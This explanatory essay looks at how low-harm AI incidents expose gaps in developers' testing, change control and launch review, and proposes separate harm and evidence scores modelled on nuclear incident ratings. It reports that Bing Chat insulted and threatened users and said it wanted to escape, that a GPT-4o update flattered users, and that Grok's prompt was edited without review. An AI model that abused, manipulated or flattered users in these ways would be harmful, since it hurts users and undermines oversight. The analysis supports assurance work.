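# What low-harm AI incidents reveal about testing, change control and launch review

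## Low-harm incidents and the checks they test

A low-harm AI incident is an event in which an AI system misbehaves, in public use or in a test, and the known direct harm is small. Direct harm means injury, loss, distress or violation of rights caused by the event itself. Examples include the early behavior of Microsoft's Bing Chat (2022 to 2023), the failures of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, and several events that Anthropic reported in 2025 and 2026. These events matter for what they reveal about a developer's assurance process, which consists of the tests, reviews, approvals and monitoring that justify its belief that a system is safe to release and keep running.

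In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot inside its Bing search engine. While Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, was testing it, the chatbot complained about past news coverage. It then called him ugly, short and overweight and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). Other testers had similar conversations. The known harm was limited to some distress, and one New York Times columnist lost a night's sleep.

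Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of the preview, traced the trouble to chat sessions of 15 or more questions. It added that people were using the chat for general discovery and "social entertainment", which the company had not fully foreseen. In a follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft conceded that internal testing would not typically turn up such long sessions. This suggests that long conversations were not a regular part of the company's tests, though Microsoft did not say that nobody had ever tried one. Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version had treated a user in India the same way months before.

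A reviewer of this event has to ask what it damaged and which safety claim it showed to be false. It upset only a few testers, but it disproved the claim that the chatbot would keep to its intended tone. Microsoft had been relying on that claim for every conversation, of any length, with anyone given access.

### How a chatbot reaches the public

Developers differ in the details, but they generally follow the same steps from training to release. They start with a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. They then "post-train" this model, a process that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. They first train it on example answers written by people or existing models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring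 answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's character. This process produces a candidate for release but doesn't establish that the candidate is safe. OpenAI also tests many small training adjustments separately before combining them, so only the later checks examine the combined model.

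The developer then writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. It should hold the model to the behaviour its developer intends. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of its safety work on the product, calls this a "metaprompt" and gives the example of an instruction to communicate in the user's language of choice. Each time someone wrote to Bing, the model received their message, the recent conversation, the system prompt and the top search results. Editing the system prompt can therefore change the product for everyone at once, with no retraining. Because the input also includes the conversation so far, the thirtieth answer in a chat comes from a very different input than the first, and tests on single questions give little evidence about it. Consistent with this, Microsoft reported that long sessions could confuse the model about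 which question it was answering, and that the model tended to take on the tone of the person writing to it.

An offline evaluation runs a candidate model on a fixed set of prompts before users see it. It should establish that the model performs well enough in the areas the prompts cover, which at OpenAI are mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI also runs safety evaluations, and a bad result on some of them blocks the launch. In the spring of 2025 these blocking evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating made-up information) more to track progress, so a model could in principle do poorly on them and still launch.

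People also test the model by hand. OpenAI's experienced model designers spend time with each candidate in what the company calls "vibe checks", which are meant to catch problems that automated tests and user statistics miss. Red teams attack a system to find out what harm it can produce. Microsoft separates red teaming, which finds instances of a harm, from measurement, which is meant to establish how often the harm occurs. To measure harmful content in Bing, Microsoft's experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong and had a conversational agent play the user. GPT-4 then labelled the transcripts, using guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones.

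In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others get the old one. OpenAI runs these tests on a small number of people and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These figures can show that people like the new version, but they are poor evidence of whether it is good for them or has rare failures. Ratings from Bing's preview had the same limit. The Microsoft post that described the long chats going wrong also reported that 71% of users had given the AI answers a thumbs up.

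Launch review is the decision to release the system or hold it back, based on all these results. It should establish that the evidence is good enough and that a particular person or group is accountable for that judgement. Results often conflict, so the decision depends heavily on which of them can block a launch.

A staged release lets in some users before the rest. Microsoft used a waitlist, and wanted to learn from the preview how people would use and misuse the product while their number was still limited. On that view, the preview served its purpose by exposing the insults. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, called such things "impossible to discover in the lab", as Fortune reported. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that this was not a responsible way to release a product that would interact with so many people. Narayanan has the stronger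 argument on this point. Some failures appear only with many users, but finding one that appears after 15 questions takes only one tester and an afternoon. The preview also had about a million users by the time Microsoft was answering reporters.

After release, monitoring of usage and user feedback should show promptly whether the system still behaves as its developer expected from the tests.

The product also keeps changing. Microsoft altered Bing daily during the preview, and its stated practice was to update its measurements whenever the product or a safeguard changed. Change control is the set of rules by which staff propose, review, test, record and reverse changes to a live system. It should establish that the system now running is the one somebody tested. Older industries have catalogued how it fails. A causal-analysis standard from the US Department of Energy (2024) gives investigators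 separate codes for failing to assess a change's risks adequately, failing to consider its interactions with the rest of the system, and failing to verify its effect. It also warns that people may make unauthorised changes, which the documents will not show.

### Claims about behaviour and claims about process

A safety claim is a statement that a release depends on and that could turn out to be false. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, evidence such as test results, and the arguments that connect the two. The method comes from fields like aerospace, rail and nuclear power. Even if a chatbot's developer never wrote a safety case, a reviewer can reconstruct the claims by asking what must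 have been true for the release to make sense.

Take an imaginary company that puts a chatbot on its website. The decision might rest on four lines:

- The model does not abuse users.
- The test conversations resemble the ones that users will have.
- Every change to the system prompt passes review before it goes live.
- If the model starts to abuse users, staff will know within a day.

Only the line about abuse describes the model's behaviour. The rest describe the company's process, and the claim about behaviour depends on them. If the test conversations are unrepresentative, there is no good reason to believe the model is polite. If an unreviewed edit goes live, any evidence of politeness comes from a version that is no longer running. If an engineer edits the prompt without telling anyone, the claim about review is false even if the model stays polite and no user suffers.

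UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, formalises this idea by requiring developers to keep "safety performance indicators". *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a blog post co-authored by Aaron Kane, defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs repair. The quantity may concern the product, such as incidents per million kilometres, or the process, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes the purpose of the indicators as detecting, during operation, that precautions planned at the design stage may not be working.

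How much a single event can prove depends on the wording of the claim. One counterexample disproves "Every change passes review", but a claim about a rate has to be tested against more data. If the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, one such incident in one car doesn't show whether the rate has been exceeded, and analysts have to look at the record of the whole fleet. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, used similar reasoning when he described the bad conversations to NPR as a handful among a million testers. The weakness of this reasoning is the choice of denominator. With invented figures, five abusive conversations in a million is one in 200,000, which may sound tolerable. If only 1,000 of the million ran past 15 questions, and all five were among those, the rate for long conversations is one in 200.

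The argument also goes out of date faster for AI systems. Once engineers have validated a design, a traditional safety case stays largely settled until the next design change or certification. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover an AI model's capabilities after training, that its behaviour shifts with prompts and fine-tuning, and that a supplier may update a model without telling the companies that build on it. Claims that were true at launch can therefore become false without any decision by the company that made them.

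### Escapes and bypassed checks

An escape is a defect that passes every check and reaches users or outside systems. *Barriers and root cause analysis* (2018), a practitioner's guide to investigating quality problems, sorts barriers after an accident into those that failed, those workers chose not to use, and those that did not exist. The same categories work for the checks on AI releases.

A defect escapes through an existing check when staff run a relevant check but it doesn't stop the defect. For example, a company might test long conversations for abuse but label the transcripts with a model that mistakes insults for jokes. This also happens when launch reviewers hear a sound warning but wrongly decide to release the system. The remedy is to improve the check or the rules for acting on its results.

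Some defects escape because no check for them exists. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. In such a case, the investigator asks whether anyone had considered the risk and, if so, why no one added a test.

Bing falls near the border between a failed check and a missing one. Microsoft's teams had run many rounds of red-team testing on the application before the preview, so a general check for hostile output existed, but there was apparently no regular check for hostile output late in a long conversation. The classification therefore depends on how narrowly the reviewer describes the defect. A reviewer can classify it fairly by first writing down the claim with its conditions, such as "does not abuse users in a two-hour conversation", and then counting the check as missing if no existing check, working properly,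 could have shown the claim to be false.

In other incidents, a check existed and might have worked, but a person or a change bypassed it, as happened with a change to Grok's system prompt in 2025. A better test would not have helped, because nobody ran the test. The investigator needs to find out who was able to make the change, what should have stopped them, and whether others had done the same before without anyone noticing. A US Department of Energy (2012) handbook on analysing safety events includes relevant questions about whether the barriers were in place, whether workers knew about them and were able and willing to use them, and whether they worked as designed. According to the handbook, a barrier is more significant the later in the work it fails, because fewer barriers follow it. An edit to a live system prompt comes very late, so if it bypasses review, monitoring is almost the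 only check left.

### "Low harm" as a judgement with a date

Aviation separates accidents, which involve substantial damage or loss of life, from incidents, which substantially raise the risk of an accident. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them. The label depends on the outcome, even though the fire may have had the same cause in both cases.

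The outcomes of AI incidents can take a long time to become known. Entries in McGregor's public AI Incident Database had no titles when it began in 2020, partly because descriptions change as people learn more. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) later proposed a separate category, the "issue", for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". Including undetected harm matters to a reviewer because a week without injury reports can mean either that no injury occurred or that nobody has found one.

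Some chatbot harms are slow and private. A week after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI listed mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among its concerns, none of which would reliably show up in a few days of user ratings. An event can also turn out to have begun earlier than first thought, as it did when the earlier exchange in India came to light. A careful reviewer therefore records "no injury known" with the date and the places where anyone looked, and reopens the rating when new facts arrive. Later news is less likely to change the finding about process, because if a change went live without review, the claim that every change passes review was false that day, whatever the damage turns out to be.

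## Scoring the harm and the evidence separately

A reviewer should give each incident a harm score for what it did to people and an evidence score for how strongly it counts against the developer's assurance process. Nuclear regulators have long worked in a similar way, because many of the equipment and procedural failures they deal with expose nobody to radiation.

### How nuclear regulators rate a harmless event

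The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) dates from 1990. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency designed it to tell the public how serious an event was. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) calls Levels 1 to 3 incidents and Levels 4 to 7 accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below it, and events without safety significance are Level 0. Chernobyl is rated Level 7 and Three Mile Island Level 5. An event in which radiation kills one person is rated Level 4.

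Raters look at harm to people and the environment, and at damage to the barriers inside a large facility, such as a melted core that stays within its containment building. They also look at "defence in depth", the safety provisions that stand between a fault and an accident. This third area covers events in which the precautions failed but nobody was hurt. The IAEA included it because a scale based only on actual consequences would put every harmless event at Level 0, whether the fault was trivial or alarming.

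For a reactor in operation, the defence-in-depth rating depends on two judgements. Raters first estimate how often the plant should expect the kind of trouble that the safety equipment exists to handle, such as a loss of outside electricity. They then judge how well the equipment would have coped. These are the ratings when the equipment was degraded but the trouble never came:

| State of the safety equipment | Trouble expected more than once in 100 years | Between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years | Once in 10,000 years or less |
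|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the plant's operating rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Below the rules, still adequate | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Inadequate | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The manual illustrates this with a reactor that has four diesel generators in case outside power fails. If the power fails and all four start, the event is Level 0. If staff discover that all four have been out of action for a month, during which the power never failed, the event is probably Level 3, provided that the plant had no other protection. The second event rates higher because a power failure during that month would have left the reactor without backup power.

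Raters can add one level if the event shows inadequate procedures, a poor safety culture or a single cause that could disable several safeguards together. Signs of a poor safety culture include breaking a procedure without prior approval and deficient quality assurance. In one of the manual's examples, a diesel generator failed during a routine test, and staff didn't test the other two safety trains as the plant's rules required. Later tests showed that both trains had been working all along, so the equipment rating was 0, but the final rating was Level 1 because the workers had broken the rules without justification. An unreviewed edit to a chatbot's system prompt that does no damage is a similar kind of event.

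An event without actual consequences can be rated Level 3 at most, and only at a facility where the failure of every safeguard could cause an accident of Level 5 or above. The maximum is lower at facilities with smaller hazards. The defence-in-depth rating therefore takes potential harm into account, and actual harm is rated under the other areas.

An AI reviewer should not copy INES's practice of publishing only the highest of its three ratings. In one example from the manual, a radiation source missing from a closed hospital injured someone so badly that they lost a finger, and the event was rated Level 3. A reactor fault that hurts nobody can also be rated Level 3, so readers can't tell from the number alone which kind of event it was.

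### Computing how close an event came to an accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also estimates how likely each near-accident was to damage the reactor core. Analysts in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme make these estimates from the event reports that plants must submit. The programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

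They use two measures, defined in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that core damage would follow, given everything that had failed. If equipment was broken for a while but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that period, by subtracting the ordinary probability from the probability with the fault.

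A broken safeguard counts as a "precursor" if the increase is at least one in a million. The threshold for disturbances depends on the plant and is sometimes higher, which excludes routine shutdowns. Any event at one in 10,000 or more is an "important" precursor, and at one in 1,000 or more it is "significant". The NRC colour-codes its inspection findings by the same measure: green below one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000 and red from there upward.

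Most reports fall well below these thresholds. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counted 165 event reports for 2024. Screening removed 141 of them, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. An inspection added a tenth that no plant had reported. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and the two "important" ones accounted for about 65% of the total risk, which a simple count of incidents would not show. Among the precursors that came from inspection findings, the most likely causes were inadequate procedures and ineffective programmes for correcting known problems.

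### Davis-Besse on both scales

On March 5, 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel head, the steel lid through which the control rods pass. According to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), a nozzle in the lid had cracked, and leaking coolant had corroded the steel around it until only a stainless steel lining held back the coolant over about 16.5 square inches. The plant's operator concluded that the crack had most probably been leaking for six to eight years. Workers found the hole after the nozzle came loose during a repair.

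The harm score is zero. The NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* says the hole caused no accident and no problems while the reactor was running, but still calls it a serious safety incident. The NRC fined the operator more than $5 million. GAO (2004), the audit office of the US Congress, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. The failed claim was roughly that inspections would find a leaking nozzle before the leak did much damage to the lid.

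The NRC reported the event to the IAEA at Level 3, as its *Summary of Meeting with the NEI on the International Nuclear Event Scale* (2002) records. The chart in use at the time described Level 3 for defence in depth as a "near accident" with no safety layers remaining. Under the manual's later edition, raters assess faults of this kind by imagining that the defective part had broken and rating that event. They then lower the rating according to how unlikely the break was, and consider whether to add a level for procedures or safety culture.

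At Davis-Besse the imaginary event is a break that lets coolant escape. The manual's examples class a small break as "possible" and a large one as "unlikely". If all emergency systems were in order, the starting rating would be 1 for the small break and 2 for the large one. If the systems were only just adequate, it would be 3. The rating therefore depends on what else was wrong with the plant, and the operator found more faults after the NRC had submitted its rating. In September 2002 it found that loose coatings and debris could have blocked the emergency sump, from which pumps draw water to keep cooling the core after a break. In October it found that debris could also have ruined the high-pressure pumps.

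The precursor analysis covered the combined effect of the corroded lid, the sump and the pumps over one year. The estimated increase in the probability of core damage was 0.006, six times the threshold for a "significant" precursor. A later NRC annual report still listed Davis-Besse as the most recent event to cross that threshold.

The calculation included the chance that the lining would have burst. The analysts asked experts how large the cavity might have been a year before its discovery and how fast it might have grown, then simulated many possible versions of that year. The lining burst in some of them, which gave a 3% chance of a large break during the year, compared with about five in a million for a normal reactor. The analysts put the chance that debris would disable the sump after such a break at 20%, and the chance that this would stop the cooling at 80%. Multiplying 0.03 by 0.2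 by 0.8 gives 0.0048, so this one path accounts for most of the total.

The result is uncertain, ranging from a few in 1,000 to several in 100 depending on the assumptions about the sump. The corroded lid alone, with the sump and pumps working normally, gave more than one in 10,000, which is enough for a red finding. The faults were worse together because the hole made the plant more likely to need emergency cooling and the debris made that cooling more likely to fail.

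Nobody can do this calculation for a chatbot with comparable confidence, because AI reviewers have no equivalent of reactor analysts' standard models of how a plant fails or their figures for how often each part breaks. Reviewers can still use the method by setting aside the fact that things turned out well and asking what else would have had to fail. The answer has to be a coarse level, as on INES, because a probability would look more exact than it is.

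Companies have reasons to dislike an evidence score. In 2002 representatives of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, told the NRC that an incorrect rating of a low-risk event could damage public confidence. They wanted plant owners to see and comment on each rating before it went to the IAEA. An AI developer could make the same complaint, and part of it is fair. The remedy is to publish the harm score beside the evidence score, so that readers don't mistake a finding about process for a report of injuries.

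### Why people merge the two scores

People judging a decision tend to be influenced by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by giving people everything the decision-maker had known and changing only the outcome. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, the version with the good outcome scored 0.70 higher on average.

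The second experiment, with 41 people and a scale from −30 to 30, included a case that resembles a skipped safety test. A woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her doctor had agreed to treat it immediately only if the probability was at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false positive in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would have raised the probability only to about 17%, so the test could not have changed the treatment and the doctor was right to skip it. Participants rated the decision −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer.

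People judging medical cases might suspect that the doctor knew something more, so the third experiment used bets with fixed odds. When a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Knowing about the bias does not seem to remove it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in their first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. That experiment had only twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues found the bias again in a preregistered repeat with 692 people online (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

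Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley extended this research to near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants judged space-project managers whose questionable decisions led to success, failure or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. They judged the near-miss managers much as they judged the successful ones. People who had learned of earlier near misses also made riskier choices. This is a particular danger with low-harm incidents. If an engineer skips review and nothing bad happens, colleagues may conclude that the review was a formality.

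AI safety work may have a similar bias. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the field is better at noticing shocking outputs than at noticing failures that weaken an organisation's ability to catch its own errors. Their paper is a perspective piece and does not measure how common those failures are.

The procedure should keep the two scores separate rather than rely on scorers' good intentions. One person can score the evidence from test records, change logs and launch notes, with any description of the damage removed, while someone else scores the harm.

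### What one escape proves

An invented example shows how much a single escaped defect should change a reviewer's mind. Suppose a developer's release process is either sound, catching 95% of defective releases, or broken, catching 50%. Based on similar companies, the reviewer starts with a 20% probability that this process is broken.

The developer then prepares one defective release, and it escapes. There are two ways this could have happened:

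- The process is broken and missed the defect: 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10.
- The process is sound and missed the defect: 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04.

The probability that the process is broken is now 0.10 divided by 0.14, or 71%. A broken process is ten times as likely as a sound one to miss any given defect, so one missed defect is strong evidence that the process is broken.

Now suppose the developer prepared 20 defective releases, and the reviewer learns only that at least one escaped. A broken process would almost certainly let at least one through, but a sound process would also do so 64% of the time, because its chance of catching all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The probability that the process is broken therefore rises only from 20% to 28%.

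If the reviewer then learns that the process caught the other 19 defects, the conclusion reverses. A process that catches half of all defects would almost never catch 19 out of 20, so the probability that this one is broken falls to about one in 79,000. Far fewer catches are enough to offset an escape. With four catches and one escape, the probability is 16%, which is still below the reviewer's starting estimate.

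These calculations do not use the amount of harm. Suppose one escape in ten injures somebody, whichever kind of process let it through. If the reviewer learns that this escape caused an injury, 0.10 and 0.04 are both divided by ten, and the answer is still 71%.

The number of defects caught makes a large difference, but outsiders rarely know it. Users may post about a defect that reaches them, while one that a tester catches usually stays in the company's internal records. So a journalist with one bad transcript cannot tell whether the right figure is 71%, 28% or close to zero. A developer that wants credit for its catches has to publish them with enough detail to show that they were real defects.

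The example also makes the simplifying assumption that each process catches all kinds of defects at the same rate. A real process can be excellent at catching wrong answers in mathematics and have no way to catch flattery. If it caught 19 wrong answers, that would be good evidence of how well it catches mathematical errors, but no evidence that it would catch flattery.

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested that organisations with very few events to learn from could examine each one in more detail and work through the ways it could have gone differently. They also noted that a near miss is ambiguous. When two aircraft almost collide, people can disagree about whether it proves there is danger or proves that the system prevents collisions. More detail about what kept the aircraft apart can settle that disagreement, and more detail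 about an AI incident can do the same.

### When the reviewer doesn't need a count

The most useful detail is a documented mechanism, meaning a record of how the defect got through. Suppose a company claims that its launch tests cover every way its model is likely to harm users, and an investigation finds that it had no test for one well-known way. That finding would be impossible if the claim were true, so the claim is false whatever its starting probability in the example, and whether the company caught 19 other defects or 19,000.

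The remaining question is whether the record is accurate. A developer's own admission is strong evidence, because the developer knows its tests and has little reason to invent a gap. OpenAI, for example, admitted that it had no launch test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. An anonymous post making the same claim would be weaker evidence, but it would be a reason to ask for the list of tests.

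The IAEA manual treats missing checks the same way. In one example, inspectors found that a plant had never completed an analysis of flooding from its own pipes. The event was rated Level 1, although no flood had occurred. In another, coolant leaked during refuelling because an interlock failed. The operators controlled the leak, and the basic rating was 0. The final rating was Level 1 because the plant's inspection programme did not cover the interlock and the deficiency had been known before the event.

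A finding of this sort shows that the tests had a gap, but not that the other tests are poor or that the missing test would have caught this defect. Establishing whether the same weakness affects other risks requires separate evidence.

### Whether harm is itself evidence

A good argument for including harm in the evidence score is that organisations put more checks around more dangerous hazards. The IAEA manual describes this at nuclear sites, where the number and reliability of safety provisions depend partly on the size of the hazard. A defect that badly hurts people has therefore probably passed more checks than one that merely annoys them, so it reveals more about the process.

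In the example, suppose that a sound process catches 99% of defects that could kill someone, because it checks for them several times, while a broken process still catches only half. The broken process is then 50 times as likely to let such a defect escape. If one does escape, the probability that the process is broken rises from 20% to 93%, compared with 71% for an ordinary defect.

This is a sound argument for counting the severity of the hazard, but not for counting the damage that happened. The developer decided how many checks to run before anyone knew how the release would turn out, so it could only have based that decision on the harm it foresaw or should have foreseen. If a defect could have killed someone and by luck did not, the 93% still applies. The form below therefore has an entry for the worst foreseeable harm, separate from the harm score.

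Actual harm is useful evidence in two situations. It can show that a hazard is worse than anyone thought, which changes what the developer should check for next time. It can also substitute for missing information. Baron and Hershey accept that an observer who does not know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably take a bad outcome as a sign of a bad decision, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. The same applies to an outsider reviewing a secretive company. As the company releases its records, the reviewer should rely on them instead of inferring from the harm.

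An absence of harm needs the same care, because it can have different explanations. It is evidence that a filter works if the filter blocked every abusive reply before users saw it, but it is evidence of very little if there was no filter and no vulnerable person happened to be using the chatbot that week.

### A form with two scores

The scale below uses four levels for each score. The evidence levels are based on the INES idea that an event is worse if fewer safeguards remained.

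| Level | Harm score | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None known | The checks performed as the developer had claimed |
| 1 | Distress, or a small loss | A check missed something it covers, but its claimed success rate may still be true |
| 2 | Serious injury, loss or violation of rights for a few people | A record shows that a safety claim was false, but another working safeguard remained |
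| 3 | A death, or serious harm to many people | A safety claim was false, and little or nothing else stood in the way of serious harm |

The form has eight entries. Here a reviewer has filled it in for Davis-Besse and for an invented case in which an engineer edits a chatbot's live system prompt without review and a colleague notices the change nine days later.

| Entry | Davis-Besse, 2002 | Invented prompt edit |
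|---|---|---|
| Harm score, with the date and where anyone looked | 0; the regulator found no accident and no operating problem | 0 after nine days; staff searched complaints and a sample of chats |
| Worst foreseeable harm | Damage to the reactor core | Abuse of a vulnerable user |
| Safety claim, with its conditions | Inspections find a leaking nozzle before it seriously damages the lid | Every change to the live prompt passes review first |
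| What happened to the check | It existed and failed for years | The engineer bypassed it |
| Source for the mechanism | The operator's root-cause report and the regulator's analysis | The prompt's edit history |
| Defects caught and missed, if known | Not needed; the damage to the lid refutes the claim | Not needed; one unreviewed edit refutes the claim |
| Safeguards that remained | Emergency cooling, with a sump and pumps that debris could disable | A filter for abusive replies, which staff tested and found working |
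| Evidence score | 3 | 2 |

If the staff in the invented case had found the filter switched off, the evidence score would be 3 and the harm score would still be 0. The harm score can also be higher than the evidence score. A chatbot might contribute to a serious injury through a rare failure that the developer had measured, disclosed and kept below its stated limit. The harm score would be 2 and the evidence score could be 0 or 1, although the injury might be a good reason to set a stricter limit.

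A reviewer who cannot yet choose between two levels should give both and say what information would decide between them. Similarly, the IAEA recommends that raters of nuclear events promptly issue a provisional rating and explain any difference when they issue the final one. For the evidence score, the missing information is usually in a list of tests, a change log or the notes of a launch meeting.

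## Finding warnings missed before launch: Bing Chat, 2022 to 2023

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers around the world in February 2023, but it had been testing earlier versions on users in India for more than two years. A review of the launch therefore has to establish what those trials revealed and who knew about it. Most of the dates below come from Microsoft's own documents and two accounts written in February 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) and a Semafor report.

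| Date | Event | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Microsoft starts testing a chat feature in India, code-named Sydney | "Earlier models", in Microsoft's words |
| Late summer 2022 | Microsoft and OpenAI start red-team tests of a new model | GPT-4, then unreleased |
| 2022, exact dates unknown | Microsoft tests a new version of Bing in India, reportedly without the approval of a joint safety board | An early GPT-4, which Microsoft at first denied |
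| November 23, 2022 | A user in India complains on Microsoft's forum | Unknown |
| February 7, 2023 | Microsoft opens the limited preview | GPT-4 |
| February 15 | Microsoft's first-week post links the bad replies to long sessions | GPT-4 |
| Mid-February | The New York Times publishes Kevin Roose's conversation with the chatbot | GPT-4 |
| February 17 | Microsoft limits chats to 5 turns a session and 50 a day | GPT-4 |
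| February 20 | Ben Schmidt, a data specialist, draws attention to the November complaint | |
| February 21 | Microsoft announces that it will loosen the limits | GPT-4 |

A turn is one question from the user and one reply from the chatbot.

### The complaint from India

The user, Deepa Gupta, posted the complaint on Microsoft's support forum under the title "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving", as Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* recounts. According to Gupta, the chatbot became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the attempt futile and said Gupta was "either delusional or paranoid".

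Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered was not sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing.

Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on them, but a hoax is unlikely. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed out that the thread dates from a week before the release of ChatGPT. It also used the code name, slightly misspelled, about three months before Roose's article made that name famous. A hoaxer would have needed to know the name and guess how the product would misbehave the following February. Reviewers should save copies of such evidence on the first day, because the forum has since gone offline, although Willison links to an archived copy.

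Windows Central notes that Gupta swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it. Because the model tended to take on its user's tone, a conversation with an angry user was a good test of the product, though Gupta's behavior might have tempted a developer to dismiss the complaint.

### Which model Gupta was talking to

When reporters asked about Sydney in February 2023, Microsoft said it was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. That account of how the trials began does not establish which model was running two years later, by which time Microsoft had been examining GPT-4 for several months.

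Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. So at least one trial there used GPT-4 and others used an older model, and no published account links Gupta's conversation to either. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* places the trials of "Sidney" in India and Indonesia between November 2022 and January 2023. Those dates fit a GPT-4 test, but they don't establish which model Gupta used. Microsoft should be able to identify it from its server logs, if it kept them.

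If the model was GPT-4, Gupta found the fault in a system closely related to the launched product, 11 weeks before the launch. If it was an older model, the complaint was weaker evidence about GPT-4, but Microsoft could easily have checked whether the new system had the same fault by sending it Gupta's messages and reading the replies.

### Whether the tests covered real use

Microsoft's decision to launch depended on a claim that its tests resembled the conversations people would have. In its first-week post, the company blamed sessions of 15 or more questions and uses it had not foreseen, effectively admitting that the claim was false.

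The company also played down how common such sessions were. According to *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023), it said that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, which means one in ten had 15 or more. The share with 15 questions may have been lower, because the count might include the chatbot's replies. Even so, a launch test should not leave out several per cent of all conversations.

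Some of the trouble also started with ordinary searches, the use Microsoft had designed for. My Modern Met describes a user who asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet, insisted that the year was 2022, and said, "You have not been a good user," when the user corrected it. In Roose's conversation, the chatbot said that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married. Microsoft might reasonably not have foreseen that conversation, but it could have expected people to ask a search engine about film times.

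Besides using red teams, Microsoft had people without hostile intent test the chat extensively before the preview, according to its April 2023 account. Microsoft does not say in that account when it began using simulated conversations to measure harmful content. A reviewer should ask whether these conversations were running before February 7 and how many turns the longest one had. If none went past ten turns, that would explain how a large testing programme missed the fault.

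The general hazard was well known. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it in less than 24 hours, after users got it to post racist abuse. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said in February 2023 that Tay had spurred the company to solve such problems. Semafor's reporter argued that executives could be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts but should have known that chatbots go wrong, especially when users provoke them. That seems right, and it weakens the excuse that the uses were unforeseen. Microsoft had known for seven years that users would goad a chatbot, although it apparently didn't expect them to keep at it for two hours.

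### Whether complaints reached the people in charge

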